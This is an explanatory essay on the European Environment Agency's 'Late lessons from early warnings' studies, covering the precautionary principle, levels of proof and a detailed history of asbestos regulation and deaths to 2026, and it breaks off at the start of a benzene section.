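# Late responses to early warnings of environmental and health hazards, and what they imply for AI delegation

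## How the late-lessons studies were made and what they count as a warning

Societies have often received credible warnings about health or environmental hazards decades before they did much about them. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency (EEA), collects fourteen such histories, and a second volume followed in 2013. The EEA is an independent body that the European Community set up in 1993 to give its institutions and member states objective information about the environment. To apply these histories to a newer technology, such as AI systems that take over decisions and work from people, readers first need to know how the cases were chosen and what counted as a warning.

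The 2001 volume covers X-rays, asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. Other chapters cover industrial chemicals: PCBs, the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, a petrol additive called MTBE that replaced lead, and tributyltin (TBT), which shipowners used to keep hulls clean. The remaining chapters cover sulphur dioxide, pollution of the North American Great Lakes, antibiotics and hormones fed to farm animals, and DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women. The full title gives the period as 1896 to 2000 because the first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896.

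Most of the contributors were not neutral historians. David Gee, who started the project at the EEA, had worked for trade unions and directed Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had done the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time, then spent much of his career at the US agency that regulates workplace exposure. The author biographies in the 2001 *Late lessons from early warnings* also list two Greenpeace scientists and a toxicologist who had advised the European Union when it defended its ban on hormones in beef at the World Trade Organization. The editors themselves drew attention to this involvement, and said they had approached only people who had already studied the case at length. Outside reviewers read the chapters. It seems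 reasonable to rely on the contributors for dates and documents, which they knew better than almost anyone, and to be more careful with their verdicts on who was to blame.

The EEA published a second volume in 2013, partly to add old cases that the first had left out, such as lead in petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and partly to examine technologies whose dangers were still in dispute, such as mobile phones, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, a repost of the agency's announcement, describes a 750-page volume with 20 new case studies. The editor chose the topics with advice from, among others, the EEA's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Unlike the settled cases, the chapters on disputed technologies cannot count as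 examples of a late response, because nobody could know in 2013 whether a warning about mobile phones, for example, would turn out to be right.

### Four questions for every case

In the introduction to *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors set out four questions that they had put to every author:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of possible harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
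- What costs and benefits followed, and how did they fall on different groups and over time?
- What can later decision-makers learn?

For the second volume the European Environment Agency expanded the list to seven.

An early warning is the first credible report that an activity or substance may cause serious harm. Credible reports can be of quite different kinds. The radiation warnings of 1896 were reports of actual injuries. The asbestos warning of 1898 came from Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who described harm to workers and a microscopic examination showing that the dust was sharp and jagged. The CFC warning of 1974 was a hypothesis about chemistry in the upper atmosphere, eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The choice of date matters because every delay is measured from it. The EEA's director conceded in the 2001 preface that some people would date the CFC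 warning earlier, arguing that scientists had missed important clues.

The editors also told the authors to judge decisions by "the spirit of the times" and not with hindsight. An official in 1940, for example, is not blamed for failing to foresee a disease that nobody had yet connected with the substance. This rule is hard to follow completely, because an author who already knows that asbestos kills will search the archives for the first report of it, and will probably find one. Officials at the time saw that report among many others, some of which proved unfounded.

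The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter in which the editors drew twelve recommendations from the cases, reviews how well the authors answered their questions. The answers on timing were clear enough. The gap between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. The authors had the most trouble with costs and benefits. Most were technical experts with no training in economics, and the editors doubted that anyone could credibly reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure. The volumes are therefore much better evidence that governments acted late than of how much earlier action would have saved on balance.

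Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, adds a second delay to the first. For cholera it is hours, while for asbestos and most of the other agents in the first volume it is decades. When latency is long, a ban does not stop the harm immediately, because people exposed years earlier continue to fall ill. A workforce or population can also look healthy for a long time while the damage builds up.

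### The precautionary principle

If harm takes decades to show, a government that waits for proof will act late. The precautionary principle is a response to this problem. In the 1970s, German scientists and officials were trying to deal with dying forests without knowing for certain what was killing them, and they wrote a principle of foresight, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, into the Clean Air Act of 1974. The version Germany set out in 1985 included monitoring to detect hazards early and a requirement that the costs of prevention not be out of proportion to the likely benefits.

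The best-known international version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify what governments should do or how much evidence is enough.

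David Gee tried to fill that gap in *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. His working definition of the precautionary principle justifies action under complexity, uncertainty and ignorance, provided that the strength of evidence is appropriate to the case and the decision takes account of the pros and cons of both acting and not acting, including who bears them. Ministers of the North Sea countries had endorsed action even where there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link" between emissions and effects, and critics often took this to allow regulation with no evidence at all. Gee replied that the words "to prove a causal link" matter, since evidence can make a link plausible without proving it. He's right about the wording, but his reply leaves open how plausible a link has to be, which is what many of the actual disputes are about.

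### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"We aren't certain" can describe several situations, and the 2001 editors thought that regulators kept confusing them.

Risk, in the technical sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. The EEA's example is asbestos from 1965 onward, once the diseases it causes were established. Ordinary risk assessment works in such cases, and reducing exposure is prevention, which needs no special principle.

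Under uncertainty, people know what might go wrong but have no good basis for assigning probabilities. The example is antibiotics in animal feed from 1969. Scientists knew the practice could breed resistant bacteria that affect humans, but not how likely that was.

Ignorance means that some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Before 1974, nobody had proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The chemicals were fairly inert and less obviously dangerous than the ones they replaced, so they would probably have passed a careful risk assessment.

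One substance can be in more than one of these conditions at once. Gee's 2013 table lists asbestos as a known risk from 1930, earlier than the agency's previous table does. Yet both volumes treat mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as completely unforeseen until 1959. On these dates, asbestos was for nearly thirty years a known risk for one disease and a case of ignorance for another. The disagreement between the two tables also suggests that the boundaries between the conditions are matters of judgement.

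The editors suggested guarding against outcomes that nobody has imagined by looking for properties that would make any surprise worse. CFCs and PCBs were both new to nature, slow to break down and sure to spread around the globe, and chemists knew enough at the outset to see that any problem would take many years to go away. The agency also distinguished ignorance across society as a whole from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant information but the people making the decision don't. Institutional ignorance can be remedied by better communication, which is much cheaper than new research.

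### Levels of proof

The level of proof is how strong the evidence must be before somebody acts. Societies use many levels, and Gee arranged some of them on a scale with rough probabilities.

| Strength of evidence | Rough probability | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Criminal conviction "beyond all reasonable doubt"; a manufacturer's evidence that a suspected substance is safe, under Sweden's chemicals law of 1973 |
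| Strong | 65–90% | The "reasonably certain" standard in the US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 |
| Moderate | 33–65% | The "balance of probabilities" in many civil courts; "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's standard for precaution |
| Weak | 10–33% | A regulator's "scientific suspicion of risk", under the same Swedish law |
| Very weak | 1–10% | Buying fire insurance for a house |

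Sweden's law appears twice because it set different levels of proof for regulators and manufacturers. A regulator needed only a suspicion to restrict a substance, while a manufacturer who wanted to clear it had to meet something close to the criminal standard. The response can also increase with the strength of the evidence. Under a 1984 British Nuclear Fuels scheme, workers with illnesses that radiation might have caused received partial compensation if the probability that it had was between 20 and 50 per cent, and full compensation if it was higher.

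The percentages are loose. Gee puts statistical significance in the top band, but significance at the usual 5 per cent level means only that chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed less than one time in twenty, not that the effect is 95 per cent likely to be real.

### A pump handle, and two ways of being wrong

The 2001 editors used a simple decision from 1854 to show why the level of proof matters. Cholera killed about 500 people in ten days around Golden Square in London. John Snow, a physician who believed that contaminated water spread the disease, investigated 83 of the deaths and found that virtually all the victims had drawn water from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. The outbreak was already declining by then. Most relevant experts thought that cholera travelled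 through the air, and a Royal College of Physicians inquiry had called Snow's theory "untenable". Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium responsible until 1884.

If the authorities had closed a clean pump, they would have made a regulatory false positive, in which a government acts on a false alarm (a warning of a harm that later evidence shows was not there). Leaving a contaminated pump open would have been a false negative, in which people treat a real hazard as harmless.

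Suppose an imaginary city has 100 suspect pumps, 50 of them foul, and the only clue is the share of the dead near each pump who drank from it. If officials close every pump that supplied more than half of the nearby dead, they might close 45 foul pumps and 15 clean ones, missing 5 foul pumps. If they worry about closing clean pumps and require nine in ten instead, they might close only 2 clean pumps but miss 25 foul ones. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the required level of proof differs. Better evidence could reduce both errors, but people keep drinking the water while officials collect it.

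Where should the bar be? Let *p* be the probability that a pump is foul, *H* the harm that closing it would then prevent, and *C* the cost of closing a clean one. Closing is the better bet when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which works out as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If leaving a contaminated pump open is 99 times as bad as closing a clean one, officials should close a pump when the probability that it is contaminated is just over 1 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Officials who wait until they are 95 per cent sure are in effect treating a needless closure as 19 times as bad as a missed hazard.

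The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made much the same argument in 1965, without algebra. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, and demand very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or household fuels they liked.

This arithmetic has limits. Under uncertainty nobody can supply *p*, and under ignorance nobody can supply *H* either. It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. In Golden Square, the pump was poisoning the same people who lost the use of it, whereas a ban on an industrial material imposes costs on its producers and benefits workers or strangers, often many years later. This is why the EEA's editors called the choice of a level of proof a political decision.

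Researchers usually hold the chance of a false positive to 1 in 20 or 1 in 100, but pay much less attention to the chance of missing a real effect, which can be large when samples are small or measurements are noisy. Philippe Grandjean, a member of the editorial team, warned in the 2013 *Late lessons from early warnings* that people often call a study "negative" when its result is not statistically significant, and then take it as evidence that no hazard exists. Caution about claiming new effects makes sense for a journal, but a regulator who applies the same standard will tend to miss hazards.

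### Only missed hazards

All fourteen cases in the 2001 volume are false negatives, meaning that governments and others once regarded the agent or activity as harmless at the prevailing levels of exposure. Someone may still have acted promptly later. Gee counts five of the 34 cases across both volumes as examples of precautionary action, including France's 1984 ban on TBT and the European ban on hormones in cattle feed.

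The editors also wanted examples of false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some, but none proved suitable. By the editors' account, people recommended *Facts versus Fears*, a 1998 American publication that claimed about 25 needless scares, but did not take up an offer to print the strongest half dozen. The editors' explanation was that the examples did not stand up to a closer look. Two other candidates came up, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium computer bug, but the volume developed neither. The first collection can therefore show how responses to sound warnings come to be late, but it can't show how often warnings are sound. The agency acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it in 2013 with a review of 88 claimed false alarms.

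## Asbestos: a century between the first warning and the ban

Asbestos is a group of silicate minerals that split into long, thin fibres. The fibres are strong and resist fire, so manufacturers wove them into cloth, wrapped them around boilers and pipes, and mixed them into cement and brake linings. Mining of white asbestos (chrysotile) began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and mines in other countries later supplied blue asbestos (crocidolite) and brown asbestos (amosite). People who inhale the dust can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

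Britain's ban took effect in 1999, 101 years after Lucy Deane's report. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, follows the history mainly through British records. It makes more sense to separate two delays than to count a single one of a century, because Deane was warning about a dust disease of factory workers, whereas most people who die from asbestos in Britain now die of cancers that nobody connected with it until the 1930s or later. The government took 33 years after Deane's report to make its first rules on asbestos dust, in 1931. After researchers reported in 1960 that brief exposure could cause mesothelioma, it took 39 years to ban the material.

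### Warnings from the factories

Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos among four dusty trades that had come to notice in 1898, partly because doctors had already attributed cases of lung damage to the work. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. All three accounts appeared in the Chief Inspector's annual reports, which circulated widely among officials and politicians. According to Gee and Greenberg, the authorities ignored these accounts, though nobody had refuted them.

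In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years. The man had spent the first ten years in the carding room, which he called the most dangerous part of the factory. He said that of the ten people working there when he started, he was the only one still alive, and that the others had died at around thirty.

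Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry on compensation for industrial diseases. He admitted that he had only the patient's word for the nine deaths. He also said he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes. Nobody checked the claim about the nine workmates or examined the people still working at the factory. One man's story is weak evidence, but nine deaths in a room of ten would have been so alarming that the claim was surely worth checking. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector, Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and described equipment for catching the dust at source. His report also had little effect.

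After experiments with rats in 1911, Britain's Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing cover to asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. An insurer that wrongly turns a worker away loses one premium, so it can act on much weaker evidence than a government department would require. Insurers later became less cautious, and by the 1990s asbestos claims were costing them enormous sums.

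In 1924 the death of Nellie Kershaw in Rochdale, where Turner Brothers had run an asbestos factory since 1880, led to the first inquest on an asbestos worker. Her doctor, Joss, said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. A pathologist, W. Cooke, agreed with him about the cause and published the case. In Leeds, where Turner Brothers had another factory, a doctor found enough patients to write a thesis on the disease. These cases and two more medical reports in 1928 persuaded the government to commission a proper study.

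In 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, published a study of 363 asbestos workers that found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The rate rose with time in the job, from zero among those with less than four years to 66 per cent among those with 20 years or more. The true figures were probably worse, because the study covered only people still at work and missed anyone who had left through ill health.

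Gee and Greenberg argue that officials could have carried out surveys of this kind soon after the first warnings. This seems a fair criticism even under the editors' rule against hindsight, because officials in 1906 could have done a survey without foreseeing the result.

### The 1931 rules

The government acted on the survey within a year. Its 1931 regulations were the first in the world on asbestos dust, and they came with medical checks and compensation. But they applied only to parts of the manufacturing process. People who cut, fitted or removed asbestos products, such as insulation workers, often breathed more dust than factory workers and had no protection under the rules.

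Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, later strongly criticised the inspectors for their record at Acre Mill, a plant in Yorkshire, which suggests that the low number was not simply because factories obeyed the rules. Companies paid very little for breaking the rules or harming their workers. Turner Brothers paid some widows of men with asbestosis £1 a week. When Nancy Tait, whose own husband died of an asbestos-related disease, helped to expose this arrangement decades later, it had changed little since the 1930s.

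### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

The first reports linking asbestos to cancer came soon after the dust rules. In 1932 a freelance investigator named Tage told the Trades Union Congress (TUC) about three asbestosis patients from a London factory who also had cancer. Thomas Legge, a former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories who was advising the TUC, suggested paying Tage a small fee to be rid of him. Yet in *Industrial Maladies*, published in 1934, Legge conceded that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed".

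German researchers took the link between asbestos and lung cancer more seriously. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12 per cent of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled white asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer in people with asbestosis eligible for compensation.

British doctors were still divided in 1951. *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung* (Owen, 1951) describes a 39-year-old ship's steward, formerly a greengrocer, who had both diseases. Twenty years earlier, he had worked in an asbestos factory for twelve months. His doctors looked into his past only after they found the characteristic asbestosis bodies in a sample from his lung. Such a long gap, with two other occupations in between, helps explain how other cases went unrecognised.

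Turner Brothers' own doctor, John Knox, was involved in the company's investigation of cancer in the Rochdale district. Three in-house studies found no evidence of lung cancer from asbestos, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they might breathe asbestos, and compared their deaths with the number to expect from national rates for men:

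| | Deaths observed | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 39 | 15.4 |
| Lung cancer | 11 | 0.8 |

On these numbers, the lung cancer rate was nearly 14 times normal. Gee and Greenberg put it at ten times. The exact multiple is uncertain because there were only 11 cases, but chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large excess. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

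The British government took another 30 years to compensate workers for lung cancer from asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis. This was partly because anyone could blame a smoker's cancer on his cigarettes. Later work on insulation workers found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50, so a smoker who worked with asbestos had about five times the risk of one who didn't.

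Mesothelioma was harder to blame on other causes because it is so rare in people with no contact with asbestos. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed a cluster of these tumours around the asbestos mines and sent some to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They toured the mining areas, asking colleagues and relatives about the patients' lives, and traced earlier contact with asbestos in all but two of 47 cases. Many of the patients had never worked with asbestos, and some had played on waste dumps as children. Contact with asbestos must have been common in a mining district, so the interviews alone couldn't settle the cause, but the paper, published in 1960, was still very strong evidence. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years on average to appear, against 20 to 25 for lung cancer.

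By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, had seen 17 patients from one asbestos plant, 15 of whom had asbestos diseases. The company refused to give him its records, so he used trade union records to trace insulation workers, who handled the finished product. Of the 392 with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. In London, Muriel Newhouse studied hospital pathology records of 76 mesothelioma cases. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. Neither researcher depended on the industry for money or data, which is probably one reason they found what company studies had missed.

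British regulations in 1969 set a limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. The limit took no account of lung cancer or mesothelioma, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that even asbestosis would affect about one in ten workers exposed at that level. People outside the industry were also still at risk. A surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital, where he studied and trained between 1966 and 1973. His exposure began two years after experts had agreed that asbestos caused the disease.

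### The latency lacuna

Murray told the 1906 inquiry that the disease was less likely because factories had become less dusty, and versions of this argument recurred for the rest of the century. Dust levels usually had fallen, but this did not establish that the new conditions were safe, because by the time any harm from them appeared, conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg coined the term "latency lacuna" for this problem.

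Suppose a factory halves its dust level every ten years, starting from 100 in 1930, and the disease takes 30 years to appear.

| Year | Dust in the factory | When people now falling ill breathed the dust | Dust at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12.5 | 1930 | 100 |
| 1970 | 6.3 | 1940 | 50 |
| 1980 | 3.1 | 1950 | 25 |
| 1990 | 1.6 | 1960 | 12.5 |

In 1960, doctors are treating people who inhaled asbestos dust in 1930. The manager replies, truthfully, that the air is now eight times cleaner, but whether the 1960 level is safe will become clear only in 1990. If the 1960 level turns out to have made people ill, the manager can again say, truthfully, that the air is eight times cleaner than it was then. He can say this in every decade, whether or not the current level is killing people, so it gives no information about whether that level is safe.

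This problem arises because latency is long and conditions keep changing. If the dust had stayed at 100 throughout, workers with 30 years of service would have provided direct evidence about current conditions.

Cleaner air does reduce the risk, and the manager deserves credit for it. If the 1930 dust eventually killed 40 workers in 100, and risk falls in proportion to dust, the 1960 dust would kill 5 in 100, which is a large improvement but still not safe. The obvious way around the gap is to calculate the risk at lower levels from the harm at higher ones, but this requires dust records and an assumption about what happens at low doses. Gee and Greenberg recommend assuming that current exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe unless there is good evidence otherwise, especially when no safe threshold is known. They also recommend keeping the cost of the measures in proportion to the benefits.

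The US Navy made a similar mistake during the Second World War. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a medical survey of four naval shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis among the men who covered pipes. All three had probably worked in dust above the recommended limit, so the investigators concluded that the job was safe below it. But the great majority of the men had less than five years' exposure. Merewether and Price had found no asbestosis among workers with less than four years' service, though two-thirds of the long-serving workers in the same industry had it. A survey of men this new to the work would have found few cases even if the shipyards had been as dangerous as the British factories.

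Knox and his colleagues did something similar in 1965 with workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory, and concluded that the specific hazards to life had possibly "been completely eliminated". Selikoff and the British Factory Department saw no such fall in disease, largely because they also counted people who used asbestos products outside the regulated areas.

The reassurance was probably better founded for asbestosis than for cancer, since serious asbestosis generally requires heavy exposure, while mesothelioma can follow much smaller doses. Someone who knew only about asbestosis might reasonably have believed that dust control would solve the problem, but that belief was much harder to defend after 1960.

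### The pensioners' party

When David Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union health and safety adviser, workers told him about colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory without much harm and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The workers took this as proof that the risk was low or absent. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", a version of the healthy-survivor fallacy, in which people infer safety from the good health of those still present and overlook the absent people who were harmed.

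Suppose two factories each hired 100 people in the same year. Decades later, 70 people from the safe factory are fit enough to attend a party, but only 40 from the dangerous one are. The guests at both parties are in reasonable health, so nobody at the second can see that 30 more people should have been there. To find them, somebody has to start from a list of all 100 recruits, trace what happened to each, and compare the number of deaths with the number expected among similar people elsewhere.

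Deane wrote in 1898 that every unhealthy industry has some old workers, "the survivors of their mates", who appear to thrive on it, and that convincing proof of harm would need comparative statistics on mortality. She did not have the time or opportunity to compile them. Murray's patient had counted his missing workmates, which made his account more informative than a visit to the carding room, where a visitor would have seen only the workers who remained. Knox, by contrast, visited the Canadian mines in 1952 and reported being assured that many workers over 70 were still employed and vigorous.

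Doll avoided most of the problem by following a defined group and counting its deaths. But the group included only men who had worked at least 20 years, so he could not measure the harm to men who died or left sooner.

Workers had their own reason to find the party convincing, because they needed the jobs just as the owners needed the profits. Gee and Greenberg count this shared interest among the main obstacles to prevention.

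### What asbestos was good for

Asbestos had benefits. According to a 1919 estimate, theatre fires around the world killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos fireproofing could have saved 95 per cent of them. Asbestos boiler insulation saved fuel, and asbestos brake linings saved lives, although Gee and Greenberg point out that better brakes also allowed people to drive faster. The industry employed many people, and Turner Brothers' annual profits reached almost £9 million in 1965.

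In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, said it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances. It said that asbestos was often irreplaceable and could save more lives than it could endanger.

*The Lancet*'s claim about lives is easier to understand given how few people were dying of mesothelioma in 1967. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports about ten times as many deaths a year in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which implies only around 250 a year in the early 1970s. A doctor counting deaths in 1967 would have seen a small fraction of those to come. But Wagner had already reported a latency of around 40 years, so *The Lancet* had reason to expect many more.

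Nobody knows exactly how many lives asbestos saved in brakes, ships and buildings. The theatre estimate is about 2,100 lives over two decades, and it covers only one use. Fireproofing was also one of the deadliest uses. The Health and Safety Executive attributes much of the high risk among former British building workers to insulation board containing brown asbestos, which builders installed as fire protection. One study suggested that building work accounted for about 46 per cent of mesotheliomas among British men born in the 1940s, including 17 per cent from carpentry alone.

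Gee and Greenberg object to *The Lancet*'s claim about replaceability because doctors had no special knowledge of engineering and presented little evidence. Many American oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Industry cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes, and asbestos was cheap partly because its price did not include the cost of treating sick workers or clearing contaminated buildings. *The Lancet* had a point about some uses, though, since certain American chlorine plants still have until 2036 to replace asbestos. This seems to justify exempting such uses from a ban, but not allowing all the others.

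### The ban and the dispute over "controlled use"

The media kept asbestos in the news from the mid-1960s. After a 1971 television programme about Acre Mill, a local member of parliament made a complaint that led to the Ombudsman's critical report, and in 1976 the government appointed the Simpson Committee to examine the whole subject. In 1979 the committee recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and sprayed insulation, which was largely obsolete. It also proposed lower dust limits for white and brown asbestos.

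The government put these recommendations into effect only after another television documentary, in 1982, about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. He was right to the extent that one patient's story can't show how common a disease is, but the statistics had been available for nearly twenty years without producing the same response.

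France banned asbestos in 1997, with temporary exemptions where no safer substitute worked. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, effective in 1999, and the EU required its members to have one by 2005. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its prime minister also telephoned Chile's president to ask him not to sign a ban, according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a 2002 review by Kazan-Allen for a group that campaigns against asbestos.

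A central issue at the WTO was whether France could have protected people by requiring careful handling of asbestos, known as "controlled use", instead of banning it. If controlled use worked, a total ban would restrict trade more than necessary. A WTO panel found for France in 2000, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001. It held that nobody had shown controlled use to be effective, that workers would still face a significant risk, and that France therefore did not have to accept it as a reasonable alternative.

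Britain's experience gives good reason to doubt that controlled use of asbestos works in practice. Britain had tried it since 1931, but the rules covered only part of the industry, led to two prosecutions in 37 years, and had hardly any influence over what builders did with asbestos board on site. Proper enforcement would have worked better, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how people will carry it out.

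The Appellate Body also accepted that a government may regulate on qualitative evidence, without a numerical estimate of risk, and may rely on a respected scientific minority. Both points make it easier to act with less proof. By 2001, though, the evidence on asbestos was overwhelming, so the case did not test how far a government could go with weak evidence.

### What an earlier ban might have saved

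The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. In a 1999 study by the consultancy Contrast Advise for Greenpeace Netherlands, H. Heerings estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The baseline was the Dutch government's projection of 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030. On these figures, the earlier ban would have prevented about 65 per cent of the cases.

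The exact number deserves caution because Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and Gee and Greenberg give the totals without the model behind them. The rough size is plausible, since EU imports of asbestos peaked in the mid-1970s, ten years after the hypothetical ban, and people exposed around that time would mostly fall ill after 2000. However, a ban in 1965 would not have removed asbestos already in buildings, and a full accounting would subtract the extra cost of substitutes.

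Even the companies might have been better off acting earlier. The American firm Johns Manville, the largest asbestos producer in the world, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. A former director, Bill Sells, later argued that medical research, insistent warnings and serious dust control could have saved lives and probably the shareholders' money too.

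### Deaths, limits and production today

About 5,000 people a year still die of asbestos diseases in Great Britain, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026). Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. A further 503 death certificates mentioned asbestosis without mesothelioma. The rest are estimated lung cancer deaths, assuming one for every mesothelioma death. Another study put the ratio for British men born in the 1940s at 0.55, which would reduce the total to roughly 3,800.

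More than 70 per cent of mesothelioma deaths are now among people over 75. Most result from the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980, so the current decline in deaths reflects changes made decades ago. The Health and Safety Executive expects deaths to keep falling through the 2030s.

Legal limits on dust at work have fallen a long way since 1969:

| Date | Limit, in fibres per cubic centimetre | Where |
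|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2 | Great Britain |
| 1984 | 0.5 for white, 0.2 for brown | Great Britain |
| Today | 0.1 | Great Britain |
| Since 21 December 2025 | 0.01 | EU |
| By 21 December 2029 | 0.002, if the finest fibres are not in the count | EU |

The figures are not exactly comparable, because authorities average exposure over different periods and laboratories count fibres differently. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says that the current European limit is an eight-hour average and that the 2029 limit will depend on the counting method. The lower 2029 figure comes from the law firm Kliemt (2024). BOHS, a professional society for occupational hygiene, reports that Great Britain has decided to keep its limit at 0.1, averaged over four hours.

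The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban in 1991. American consumption fell sharply anyway. *Asbestos*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Flanagan, 2026), reports a peak of 803,000 tons in 1973 and no more than 500 tons in any year since 2018, and attributes the fall to health and liability concerns. Expensive lawsuits seem to have caused most of the reduction that the 1989 ban was meant to achieve, although they came after people had been exposed.

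In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, with long transition periods. The ban on importing raw fibre took effect that May, although the last recorded imports had come in 2022. Most of the chlorine plants that still use asbestos must stop by 2029, and the rest by 2036. The last exemption, for gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material, ends in 2037. In 2025 the agency considered rewriting the rule, then dropped the plan (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025).

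On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule because none of the challengers, who included chemical companies' associations, a trade union and public health groups, had shown standing to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The judges did not decide whether the rule was lawful, and another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the rule is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, to survive an appeal, but that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

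Flanagan estimates that the world used 930,000 tons of asbestos in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2000. Demand is strongest in Asia, where it goes into cement pipe, roofing sheets and other building materials. Mesothelioma typically takes at least 30 years to appear, so most of the cases caused by asbestos used in 2025 will come after the mid-2050s.

Russia mined an estimated 310,000 tons in 2025, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. The Russian figure is doubtful. USGS (2025) had estimated 600,000 tons for 2024, which Flanagan's edition cut to 306,900. But *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), published by the campaign group IBAS, quotes newer information that Russian output never really fell. If Russia still produces around 600,000 tons, the world total is about 1.25 million tons and the recent decline is much smaller than it looks. Brazil's supreme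 court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. The country's only producer was still exporting in 2025, under a state law that gives it five years to stop after it and the state agree on a plan to close the mine. They had not agreed on one by the end of September 2025.

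## Benzene: how the required level of proof delayed a stricter limit

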